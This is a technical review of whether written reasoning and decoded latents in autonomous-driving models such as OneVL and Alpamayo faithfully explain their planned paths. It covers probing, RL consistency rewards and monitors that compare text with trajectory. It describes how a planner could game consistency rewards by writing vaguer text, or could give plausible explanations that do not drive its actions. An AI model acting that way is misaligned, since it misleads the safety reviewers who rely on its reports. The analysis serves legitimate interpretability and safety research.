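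Output networks can make latent vectors readable, as in GeoVLDrive. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) takes a similar approach with LECDrive, which has task-specific groups of latents and additional perception networks. But a label such as "geometry" shows only what the latents were trained to contain, not what the planner uses from them.

### A decoder that writes the explanation

OneVL, a driving model from Xiaomi EV, can produce both text and images from its latents. According to *OneVL* (2026), it works as follows:

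1. The main model processes the front camera image, the car's speed, acceleration and past path, and the navigation command. A fixed series of latent tokens comes next. The tokens are the same in every scene, but the vectors that the model computes at their positions are not.
2. The model writes the path after the latents.
3. If someone wants an explanation, a language decoder takes the vectors at the language latents, along with features of the current image, and writes a chain of thought.
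4. A visual decoder takes the vectors at the visual latents and the same image features, and predicts what the camera will show half a second and one second later.

The car can drive without either decoder. Xiaomi EV removes both at run time and suggests using them afterwards, for example in safety audits.

In one scene, the decoded text is an instruction to yield to a pedestrian on the crosswalk ahead. In another, it gives the "likely" reason for going straight, that a large building and some parked cars would block a left turn. That is an odd reason to go straight, and the word "likely" makes it read like an onlooker's guess rather than the model's account of its own decision.

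The training text helps explain this style, because none of it records OneVL's own reasoning. The decoder learned to write what another model would have written about the scene. For NAVSIM, a vision-language model turned object and lane labels into explanations. For another dataset, Xiaomi EV used the released Alpamayo-R1 model to write the explanations.

Xiaomi EV evaluated the text on 500 NAVSIM scenes. The table compares OneVL with a model that writes its reasoning before the path and with SIM-CoT, an earlier language-model method that also decodes its latents into text. All scores are out of 100.

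| Model | Planning | Decision matches the annotation | Similarity to the annotation | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 88.29 | 73.20 | 79.75 | 81.86 |
| OneVL | 88.84 | 71.00 | 78.26 | 79.13 |
| SIM-CoT | 84.21 | 67.20 | 76.25 | 78.73 |

By these measures, OneVL's decoded text is nearly as good as ordinary written reasoning. The difference in matching decisions is only 11 scenes.

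It is less clear how well the text matches the scene. The judge received the camera image, but its score combines correct perception, predicted motion, the driving decision and fluency, so a score of 79 doesn't mean that 79% of the texts describe the scene correctly.

None of the scores measures whether the text matches the path OneVL planned. The "decision" column compares the decoded decision with the annotation. If both are "keep lane" but the model plans a lane change, the text still counts as correct. *OneVL* concludes that the decoder provides faithful explanations of the model's reasoning, but these results only support calling them plausible.

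SIM-CoT plans worse than a version of the model with no reasoning, which scores 87.47, but the judge rated SIM-CoT's text only 0.4 points below OneVL's. A decoder can evidently write respectable explanations for a model even when its latents do little to improve its driving.

### How an accurate decoder can mislead

OneVL's decoder receives the image as well as the latents, so it may get much of its explanation from the image. Suppose the latents contain only "slow down", which the main model inferred from the car's recent motion, and the image shows a pedestrian crossing. The decoder writes "yield to the pedestrian". This text matches both the scene and the path, although the latents contain nothing about the pedestrian.

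Hiding the image from the decoder wouldn't fully solve the problem. If vehicles in the training data slowed mostly because of a vehicle ahead, the decoder could learn to give that reason for any "slow down" latent. The explanation would usually be right, but the reviewer couldn't tell when it was wrong.

The predicted images have the same weakness. Xiaomi EV trained the visual decoder to predict future frames from the current image alone before connecting it to the latents. A realistic picture of the road one second ahead is therefore poor evidence that the latents contain a prediction.

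The missing comparison is a decoder that receives only the image. The latents' contribution to the text would then be

score with image and latents − score with image alone.

OneVL's evaluation includes no such decoder. Some information probably comes through the latents, since the language decoder doesn't directly receive the navigation command or the car's speed. But a decoder that recovers "turn left" from the latents may only be repeating the command.

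Even information that is in the latents may not affect the path. OneVL's decoders take as input the main model's last-layer output at the latent positions. The path tokens never use that output, because each transformer layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer before. Overwriting those last-layer vectors could therefore change the decoded text completely without changing the path.

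The last-layer vectors come from earlier ones that the path tokens can read, so the text and the path probably share some information, but the decoder's accuracy can't show which. Training OneVL without the language decoder lowered its planning score by only 0.31 points, so the model can learn to plan well without latents that support an explanation.

A faster version of OneVL connects the planner more closely to the language decoder. A small network computes the whole path from the vector at the last latent position, which cuts planning time from 4.46 to 0.24 seconds but lowers the score to 86.83. That position belongs to the language latents, so the planner and the language decoder can presumably both take that vector as input, though they may use different parts of it.

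### Probing and steering internal vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To find out whether a vector h contains information about pedestrians, they record it in many scenes with and without one, then fit a direction w and a constant b so that

probability of a pedestrian = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

If the probe works on new scenes, the information is present. To find out whether the planner uses it, they can steer the model by replacing h with

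h′ = h + αw

and running the rest of the network. A positive α makes the probe more confident that there is a pedestrian. If the planner uses the same information in the same form, the car should brake.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) show why the steering step is necessary. They created simulated street scenes that were identical except for one feature, such as a pedestrian, and probed small vision-language models, including one fine-tuned for driving. Simple probes could detect whether an object or person was present from the middle of the image encoder to the last layer of the language model. The direction an object was facing was much harder to detect, and even simple features were harder to detect when objects were farther away.

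In some cases, the probe found the right answer in the model's vectors but the model answered incorrectly, which Theodoridis and colleagues call a cognitive failure. The models in this study answer questions about images, but a planner could fail to use available information in the same way.

Steering can also fail when the probe and the planner use different copies of the same information. Suppose a vector contains two numbers that both equal 1 when a pedestrian is present and 0 otherwise. The probe reads only the first, and the planner brakes if the second is above 0.5. The probe is perfectly accurate and the planner does respond to pedestrians, but changing the number the probe reads has no effect on the path.

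*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses a related problem in the robot model OpenVLA-OFT. The probe's direction and the vector that produces the robot's actions belong to different spaces, so the direction has to be converted using the derivatives of the action network before it can steer the robot. A probe direction that fails to steer a car might need a similar conversion.

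Two studies from 2026 did alter internal features of driving models. Both used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where most of the strengths zᵢ are zero. Researchers can then inspect the scenes that activate a feature and give it a label.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a planner with one front camera and no language model. The planner combines the image, the car's past motion and the intended route in a single vector of 384 numbers, from which it proposes paths. They edited images to change a traffic light or a stop sign, kept the other inputs fixed, and recorded which features responded. They also strengthened and weakened individual features, rebuilt the vector and ran the rest of the planner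 on it. The path's sideways displacement, curvature and braking changed steadily with the feature's strength.

This is good evidence that the planner uses some of the features. But Gagvani and colleagues steered each feature in the scenes where it was most active, so the effects may be weaker elsewhere. A large change can also produce a vector unlike any in the planner's training, and the car might then brake regardless of what the feature represents. Testing changes of the same size in random directions would help rule this out.

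Their results also show that a high decoding score can be unimpressive. Groups of features identified the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, but the planner receives that route as an input. A reviewer could easily mistake this decoded navigation instruction for an understanding of the scene. When they combined 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds or so came from the route and past motion alone, though the exact share depends on which routes and histories they chose.

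Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied planners that score many candidate paths. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured

average of |score before − score after|

for outputs such as collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance. They also suppressed features associated with errors, which improved driving scores without retraining the model.

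This shows that the features matter, but not that their labels are right. A feature labelled "red light" might respond to intersections instead, and suppressing it could still change the traffic-light score. Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the effect, which a reviewer needs in order to check an explanation. Zeng and Dong list an older, related method, Exp-Latent, which perturbs the latents of a model that turns camera images into steering commands.

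### Latent reasoning in language models

Language models provide more direct evidence about latent reasoning tokens, and some of it is discouraging. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) slightly changed the latents of Coconut, the 2024 language-model method. In LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, these changes altered the model's behaviour less than 5% of the time, while changes to written reasoning did so up to 50% of the time. The paper concludes that Coconut's latents are placeholders that do not carry real reasoning.

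The comparison may overstate the difference, because changing a vector slightly is not equivalent to changing a word. A network's answer could stay the same under small disturbances but change substantially if researchers swapped in all the latents from another problem. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that latents affect the answer just because they come before it.

This warning plausibly applies to driving too, since most of LaST-VLA's improvement over text came without training its latents to represent geometry or motion.

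I don't expect the 5% figure to carry over to driving models, because a planned path can change by any amount, while an answer to a question either changes or doesn't. A driving model can also rely on images and recent motion, which could make its latents matter even less.

Driving latents, however, often receive more guidance during training. Luo and colleagues observe that earlier latent methods typically learn only from the final answer. CODI is an exception. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI also trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. OneVL's latents must also support predictions of the road ahead, so they may contain information that Coconut's do not.

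When Xiaomi EV tested both older methods on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, Coconut scored 84.84 and CODI 83.92, both below the 87.47 of a model that planned without reasoning. Evidence that Coconut's latents are inert in language tasks may therefore have little bearing on latents that do improve driving.

### Altering a latent and predicting the path

A convincing test would combine decoding with an intervention:

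1. Run the model on a scene and save its latents, the decoded text and the path.
2. Change part of the latents, keeping the images, past motion, instructions and random numbers fixed.
3. Decode the altered latents without giving the decoder the image.
4. Ask someone who has seen the original path, but not the new one, to predict from the two texts how it should change.
5. Generate the new path and check the prediction.

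The prediction should be about the manoeuvre, such as braking earlier or moving left, because a sentence about yielding can't determine every waypoint. Tang and colleagues recommend judging an intervention at the level of detail that the reasoning contains. Researchers should also repeat step 4 with texts from randomly chosen scenes. If those texts predict the change equally well, the correct texts don't improve the prediction.

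| Decoded text | Planned path | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from "yield" to "proceed" | Gets longer | The decoder describes information that the planner uses |
| Changes from "yield" to "proceed" | Stays the same | The decoder reads something that the planner ignores |
| Stays the same | Gets longer | The planner uses something that the text leaves out |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The change affected nothing that either one uses |

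The third row matters as much as the second because a decoder might correctly report every decision to yield and still omit the information that makes the car drive on. Researchers therefore need to look for changes that move the path as well as changes that alter the text.

No one appears to have run this test on a driving model with latent reasoning. *OneVL* decodes its latents but doesn't alter them. Gagvani and colleagues label features, alter them and measure the path, but their planner has no reasoning tokens or decoded explanations. Tang and colleagues, who surveyed 171 papers, recommend decoding or probing latents for motion and risk as a goal for evaluation, but ran no interventions themselves.

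The faster version of OneVL would be a good first test case, because its planner reads a single vector. Copying that whole vector from another scene would prove nothing, since the planner would produce the other scene's path. Searching for the smallest change to the vector that flips the text from "yield" to "proceed" would be risky, because it might find a quirk of the decoder that never occurs in real driving.

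A better way to change the latent vector would be to use pairs of real scenes, with the pedestrian present in one and edited out of the other. Researchers could average the difference the pedestrian makes to the vector over many pairs, then subtract that average from the vector for a new scene with a pedestrian. If the decoded text changed to "proceed" and the planned path got longer, that would be the first good evidence that a reviewer can trust explanations decoded from a driving model's latents, at least for pedestrians.

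## Can training make the reasoning faithful?

A decoder can only describe what a model already computes. Developers could instead train the model to use its written reasoning when it plans. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does little to encourage this, because each recorded scene comes with one explanation and one path. The explanation nearly always fits what the cameras show, so a model can ignore the words and plan nearly as well from the images. Reinforcement learning (RL) could do more, because it scores the model's own outputs, including those in which the text and the path disagree.

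### Alpamayo-R1's three rewards

*Alpamayo-R1* lists contradictions between reasoning and action among the problems that SFT leaves behind. NVIDIA tries to reduce them with an RL method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of outputs for the same scene. Output i receives a reward rᵢ and has an advantage of

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the group's average reward. Training makes outputs with a high advantage more likely, and a penalty keeps the model close to its SFT version.

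The reward adds up three scores:

- For reasoning quality, a large reasoning model compares the text with the reference explanation and the latest camera images, and gives it 0 to 5 points. Full marks require the right behaviour and the right causes.
- For agreement, software converts the trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and searches the text for the intended behaviour. The score is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't. Text without a recognisable decision also gets 0.
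- For trajectory quality, a formula penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Average displacement error (ADE, m) | Reasoning score | Agreement | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| RL for reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
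| RL for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| RL for reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

The reported gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in agreement come from the third row. In one example, the SFT model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. After RL, the path included both the stop and the acceleration.

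The second row is more informative about faithfulness. Rewarding only the reasoning led the grader to rate the explanations much higher, but they matched the path less often than before. If the SFT model's path had closely followed its text, the path should have changed to match the improved text.

The gains in the third row need some caution because the reasoning model that graded the final results also supplied the reward, so the higher score may partly reflect that model's biases. RL also works through the language model's own trajectory tokens, so the agreement it teaches between reasoning and trajectory will carry over to the car's driving only if the action expert responds to the text as the language model does.

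### What a reward for agreement can teach

Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side. The model writes "left" with probability p and, independently of what it wrote, plans a path to the left with probability q. The text and the path then agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose the text says "left" with probability p and the path independently goes left with probability q. If p and q are both 0.5, the text and path agree half the time. The model could raise this to 100% by making the path follow the text, or by always writing "left" and always going left, with no connection between the two. At p = q = 0.9, independent text and paths agree at a rate of 0.82, so a score like NVIDIA's 0.85 doesn't require the path to depend on the text.

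A coincidental match between the reasoning and the trajectory earns the same reward as a causal one. Once the two match in every output in a group, this part of the reward no longer favours one output over another, so it does not train the model to replace coincidental matches with causal ones.

In some scenes, the reward could still teach the model to make its path depend on its text. If the model sometimes writes "left" and sometimes "right" for the same obstacle, a path that ignores the text will often disagree with it. Making the path follow the text would fix this, even if the model never settles on one side. The model is less likely to learn this dependence at a red light, where the text and the path can agree because both follow the light.

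### Alpamayo-R1 compared with Alpamayo 1.5

The public version of Alpamayo-R1 did not go through this RL stage. NVIDIA's repository page, *Alpamayo 1* (the model's newer name), lists the RL-trained weights as not included in the release. Outside tests of R1 therefore describe a model that has had only SFT. Alpamayo 1.5 has had RL, so it is tempting to compare the two models as before and after RL.

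Nguyen and colleagues inserted the same sentences into both models in the CARLA simulator. In R1, text about stopping shortened the two-second path by 0.043 metres for a pedestrian and 0.066 metres for a stationary car, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.051 metres. These shifts are in the right direction even without RL, but they are very small.

They describe these effects as three to five times weaker than in Alpamayo 1.5, but the average shifts give a wider range. Compared with 1.5's results on the urban road, R1's response is about eight times weaker for the pedestrian text, six times weaker for the stationary car and only 1.6 times weaker for accelerating.

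Manalu and colleagues found a similar difference on real recordings, but only for some edits. The table gives the shifts in metres of ADE. For text edits, the effect of a paraphrase has been subtracted from the shift.

| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | 0.070 | 0.475 |
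| Rewrite the decision | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Contradict it with a fixed template | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The swapped decision moved the path almost seven times as far in 1.5 as in R1. But a language model's rewrite of the original decision moved R1's path by 0.483 metres, about three-quarters of the effect in 1.5. This may be because R1 responds to a new decision mainly when the rest of the sentence fits the scene, while 1.5 responds more generally. The rewrite usually mentions the same objects as the original, such as a truck that is now on the other side of the lane, whereas a sentence from another scene may mention speed bumps that aren't there.

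Deleting the text reversed the ranking, moving R1's path much more than 1.5's. So 1.5's path depends less on having the reasoning text but is more easily redirected by the text's content.

NVIDIA's RL directly rewards agreement between the text and the path, but oddly, this agreement did not clearly improve in outside tests. When the text stated a left or right, each model's path matched it only about half the time. Bends in the road make this a poor measure, but the speed comparisons in CARLA were also mixed. The path's dependence on the text does seem to have increased, although the published reward does not measure it.

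RL may be responsible, but the comparison can't establish that. Manalu and colleagues state that the models differ only in post-training, but according to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-R1.5*, the newer model uses Cosmos-Reason2 as its language model, whereas R1 uses Cosmos-Reason. Nguyen and colleagues also mention 1.5's additional training data, yet still credit RL with strengthening the effect of the text.

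NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists text-guided trajectory planning among the new features of Alpamayo 1.5, and this difference could matter even more. To follow navigation instructions, a model has to learn to change its path in response to words. That might also make its path more responsive to its own reasoning, even without a reward for agreement.

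NVIDIA released RL training scripts for R1 in April 2026, which makes a cleaner experiment possible. Researchers could train two copies of the public weights on the same scenes, one with the agreement reward and one without, and then rewrite the reasoning of both. Alpamayo 2 Super also went through RL, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, but testing it would not settle the question because it has a much larger language model and other new abilities.

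### Rewarding only the path

Song and colleagues used RL to test whether their models' dependence on speed and past motion came only from SFT. They applied GRPO to 1,000 new scenes and rewarded accurate locations and velocities and the correct output format. They describe this as a way to strengthen the link between reasoning and planning, but no reward depended on whether the planned path followed the written reasoning.

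RL did not improve the model that had already learned to reason. Its score for three-second plans fell from 92.56 to 92.25 in open-loop testing and from 92.38 to 91.74 in closed-loop testing. The same model's path followed a falsified motion history while its text still supported the correct manoeuvre, so RL had not made the text determine the path.

Song and colleagues also applied RL to a model without driving SFT. With the driving priors, its open-loop score rose from 31.50 to 77.84, but a version without the priors scored only 27.84. They conclude that RL rewarded shortcuts and left the model without priors well below the original. That is true of the open-loop score, but its closed-loop score was higher than the original's, at 55.44 compared with 36.99.

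These experiments show that a reward for accuracy isn't enough to make the reasoning faithful when the priors already predict the path. They provide little evidence about rewards like NVIDIA's, which score the text and its agreement with the path. Song and colleagues replaced the written decisions only in the SFT model, so they did not directly measure whether RL changed the text's influence on the path.

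Foutter and colleagues checked whether better reasoning came with better paths in 200 outputs from the SFT and RL versions of Alpamayo. An annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether each explanation fitted the scene. The researchers separately checked which path was closer to the human driver's. The RL model's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its explanation was better, but it also improved in some cases when both explanations were wrong or the annotator preferred the SFT model's.

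Splitting the 200 outputs into these categories left small groups, and Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. Still, in some cases the path improved while the explanation stayed just as bad or got worse, which suggests that RL can improve driving without the improvement coming from the visible text.

### Pinocchio's five checks

Foutter and colleagues responded by training a critic, called Pinocchio, to score every step from the image to the path. It estimates whether:

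1. the scene description matches the image;
2. the justification follows from the scene description;
3. the speed and steering labels match the justification;
4. the path carries out the labels;
5. the path does what the justification describes.

The last check overlaps with the previous two, but it can catch a justification that describes braking when the planned path includes none and the label is vague enough to fit that path.

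The critic, Pinocchio, was trained on 40,000 examples. Some came from the planner's own outputs and from annotated human driving. Others were made by swapping parts between scenes or having a language model introduce a subtle contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled each example. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio, a much smaller model, reached 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples) on held-out data.

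The paper defines the second check as a comparison between the justification and the written scene description, but the instructions for Gemini are to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. If the labels follow those instructions, none of the checks tests whether the justification uses the description, so a planner could write a correct description, justify its trajectory without using it, and still pass.

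The reward for an output is

r = −ADE + log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅ + format,

where Pₖ is the critic's estimated probability that check k is satisfied, and the format term penalises outputs with missing parts. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.01, the total drops to −5.03, which costs the model as much as 4.5 metres of ADE. One serious contradiction can therefore outweigh a large gain in accuracy.

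### More consistent text in Germany

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with several other rewards, starting each training run from the same SFT model. One rewarded only a low ADE. Another used a language model to compare the output with a reference, much like NVIDIA's reward for reasoning quality.

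| Reward | ADE (m) | All five checks passed (%) | Description matches image (%) | Path matches justification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Path accuracy | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Language-model judge | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, and its average displacement error was only about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. Its overall advantage over the judge was fairly small, and the planner trained with the judge described the scene more accurately. Pinocchio did better at matching the justification to the path, which is closer to faithfulness.

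Gemini labeled the critic's training data and also graded these results, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Gemini was also instructed to accept a vague justification as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about motion. A planner could therefore raise its score by writing vaguer text, and the reported scores would not reveal this. NVIDIA's agreement reward is stricter on this point, because text without a clear decision earns no reward.

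The accuracy reward raised the match between the justification and the path from 43.2% to 59.1% without rewarding that match, probably because a more accurate path is also more likely to fit a sensible explanation. Any of these scores can therefore rise substantially because both outputs suit the scene, even if the path depends no more on the text than before.

### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

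Foutter and colleagues' proposition that a faithful model must be consistent uses the same five checks. A perfect judge gives each one a 1 or a 0, and multiplying the verdicts gives

F = R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅.

According to the proposition, F always equals 1 for a mechanistically faithful model, meaning one in which each written step alone determines the next and the last step determines the path. For example, if the justification comes only from the description, everything in it should trace back to the description. The same applies at each later step, so the judge should find no contradiction.

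The proof sketch also has to assume that each step carries out the meaning of the one before, because causal dependence alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, a model could base its path entirely on its label but turn right whenever the label is "turn left". The judge would find the two inconsistent even though the label controlled the path. The assumption is reasonable if the purpose is to explain the path to people.

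A match between the text and the path doesn't show that the text determined the path, which limits what training with this reward can achieve. Pinocchio receives the image, the text and the path, but not the computation that connects them. It therefore has to reward a model that plans from the images and writes a matching account as highly as one whose text determines the path. A more accurate critic would detect more contradictions, but it still couldn't distinguish these two models.

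### The test with inserted hazards

Foutter and colleagues tested how the planners respond to unusual dangers by using Gemini to add hazards to the front-camera images from 66 of the German scenes. The hazards included a fallen cyclist, a fire and a vehicle driving the wrong way. Gemini then compared each model's outputs before and after the edit. The table counts only responses that received the highest score.

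| Model | Text identifies the hazard and reacts (%) | Path reacts (%) | Text and path react consistently (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio reward | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Language-model judge reward | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Path accuracy reward | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the 7.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is about five scenes versus three. The comparison may also be unfair to Alpamayo, because it normally receives several frames from four cameras and the hazard was added to a single front-camera frame.

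The planner trained with Pinocchio adjusted its path in response to the hazard in about 21 scenes, more than any other model, but its text properly identified the hazard in only about 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the planner clearly adjusted its path while its text missed the hazard or described it vaguely or incorrectly. In these scenes, the image probably influenced the path without the help of the explanation.

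The text and the path both reacted in five of the 66 scenes, which is about as often as chance would predict. If the text reacted in 18.2% of scenes and the path independently reacted in 31.8%, both would react in 5.8%, or about four scenes. Five is too few to suggest that the planner was acting on what it wrote. The training may have made the planner more responsive to hazards, but this test doesn't show that it made the reasoning faithful.

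### Rewarding a response to different text

A more direct approach is to reward the model when its path depends on its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues tried this in a baseline called ADE-Swap. For each output, they took the planned path and asked how probable the model would consider it after reading reasoning that called for a different manoeuvre. The reward is

tanh(10 · [p(path | own reasoning) − average p(path | swapped reasoning)]),

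with the scene held fixed. Here p is the geometric mean of the waypoint probabilities, and the average covers five swapped texts. If the model gives its path the same probability whatever the text says, the reward is zero.

The planner trained with ADE-Swap passed all five consistency checks in 43.9% of the German scenes, hardly more than the 43.4% for the one trained with the accuracy reward. ADE-Swap wasn't meant to improve consistency, so the small difference doesn't mean it failed. Foutter and colleagues did not report how far the trained planner's path moved when its reasoning changed, so we can't tell whether ADE-Swap made the path depend more on the reasoning.

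The reward also has a weakness, because it requires the swapped text to make the original path less likely but not to make the new manoeuvre more likely. If each waypoint has a probability of 0.6 with the model's own text and 0.4 with the swapped text, the reward is tanh(2) = 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. A planner with very precise predictions could get this reward by shifting every waypoint a few centimetres in any direction. ORION's path also moves when its text changes, but not in the way the new words imply.

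Another baseline, ADE-Reason, rewarded reasoning that made the model's own path easier to predict. It passed all five checks 25.0% of the time, less often than the SFT model. Text can help predict a path without describing it correctly. For example, if the model always mentioned a parked car before turning left, mentioning one would help predict the turn even on an empty street.

A better way to compute the reward would be to insert a different decision into the reasoning, generate a new path and check whether the path carries out that decision. The check could use NVIDIA's rules for comparing text with movements. Recorded driving has only one path per scene, so it rarely provides such examples, but a simulator could provide several paths for the same scene.

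It is difficult to choose which written decisions the car should be trained to obey. Rewarding a model for accelerating towards a pedestrian because its text says the road is clear would give the text more influence over the trajectory, but it would also make the car more dangerous. Developers could limit the training to choices that are safe either way, such as which side of an obstacle to pass or whether to change lanes on an empty road. The planner might then learn to follow its text in those cases and still brake for a visible pedestrian.

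### Forcing the path through the text

Developers could also prevent the planner from using anything except its written reasoning. In the strict design that Foutter and colleagues define, the path depends only on the final labels. Their own planner can still use the image while writing its waypoints. Pinocchio rewards outputs that look as if they came from the strict design, but it doesn't enforce that design.

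Even if developers blocked the planner's attention to the images, it could still get image information from the vectors at the words. To prevent this, they would have to pass the finished text to a second network that processes the words from scratch. They would also have to withhold past motion from the planner, or at least ensure that it couldn't infer the manoeuvre from that motion.

Such a planner would need more detailed text than Alpamayo writes. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and the text says that a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead. To stop in that distance, the planner needs to brake at

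12² / (2 × 40) = 1.8 metres per second squared.

If the text rounds distances to the nearest 5 metres, it could give a true distance of 37.5 metres as 40, and the car would stop 2.5 metres too late. Frequent updates could correct this as the car approached, but only if the model could write new text quickly enough.

Some 2026 models make partial progress toward faithful reasoning. LaST-VLA passes scene information through its latent tokens early in training, and Senna-2's planner follows a short command about speed, but neither model requires the trajectory to be derived from written reasoning.

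A planner that took only the manoeuvre from the text would still be exposed to the text's mistakes, and human reviewers found a third of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations unreliable. The planner would need a way to override the text when the cameras show a danger, and in those cases the text would no longer explain the path.

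## What can a safety reviewer conclude from the reasoning?

A safety reviewer usually has to judge a finished model, whatever its training rewarded. The reviewer might use the written reasoning to explain something the car did, to catch a bad plan before the car carries it out, or to support a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Only some of these uses require the reasoning to be faithful.

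Explaining a past decision requires the most evidence. If a car swerved and a cyclist is logged as the reason, the reviewer needs evidence that the car's path would have been different if the text had been different. An average effect over hundreds of other scenes can't show whether the logged reason contributed to this particular swerve.

Flagging a bad plan requires much less than explaining it. An alarm based on the written reasoning only has to go off more often for dangerous paths than for safe ones. This is possible even if the planner never uses the text.

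What a developer has to show in a safety case depends on what they claim. If they claim that training on reasoning reduced collisions, collision tests are enough, and the reasoning only has to be functional. If they claim that a monitor catches most dangerous plans, they have to measure how many it catches. If they claim that the car yields because of the hazards it writes about, the text has to be faithful in all the conditions the car will drive in.

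### Why a mismatch can help when the planner ignores the text

A safety reviewer can learn something when the written reasoning and the planned trajectory disagree, even if neither affects the other. Similarly, when two altimeters disagree, a pilot learns that at least one is wrong.

Suppose the right decision is always either to yield or to proceed. The planner gets it wrong in 2% of scenes, the text gets it wrong in 10%, and the errors are independent. The two then disagree in

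0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.6%

of scenes, and the path is the wrong one in 1.8 / 11.6 = 15.5% of those. A mismatch therefore makes a wrong path almost eight times as likely as before. The alarm catches nine out of ten wrong paths, although most alarms are still false because the text makes more mistakes than the planner.

Comparing the text with the path catches errors only if the two tend to fail in different scenes. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the language model and the planner, both can treat the road as clear, and the check finds no mismatch. In the extreme case, the planner always follows its text. This dependence makes the text a good explanation of the path, but it also means the path matches the text even when the text is wrong, so a consistency check can't catch the mistake.

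### Three monitors for Alpamayo 1.5

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum built three monitors to detect mismatches between Alpamayo 1.5's text and its path:

- The rule-based monitor searches the text for about 200 known phrases and converts the path into labels using thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every stated manoeuvre appears in the path in the same order.
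- The ego-frame monitor gives the text and the raw waypoints to a judge, usually a large language model. The judge scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map.

The monitors were tested on the 100 outputs whose text human annotators had judged reliable. In 26 of these, the path did not match the text. Separately, the annotators judged nine of the 100 paths unsafe. The table shows the results for the rule-based monitor and some combinations of monitor and judge.

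| Monitor and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | F1 | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Raw waypoints, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 | – |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | – |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 |
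| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 |

F1 combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of mismatches that the monitor catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, a precision of 0.84. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatched pairs, a recall of 0.81. With the same judge, adding lane information cut the number of matching pairs wrongly flagged from 15 to 4, mostly because the judge no longer mistook bends in the road for sideways manoeuvres.

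Some errors remained. One judge rejected a text about stopping because the nearly stationary car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. The judges also had trouble with "keep distance" because the monitors reported the car's speed but not its distance from the vehicle ahead.

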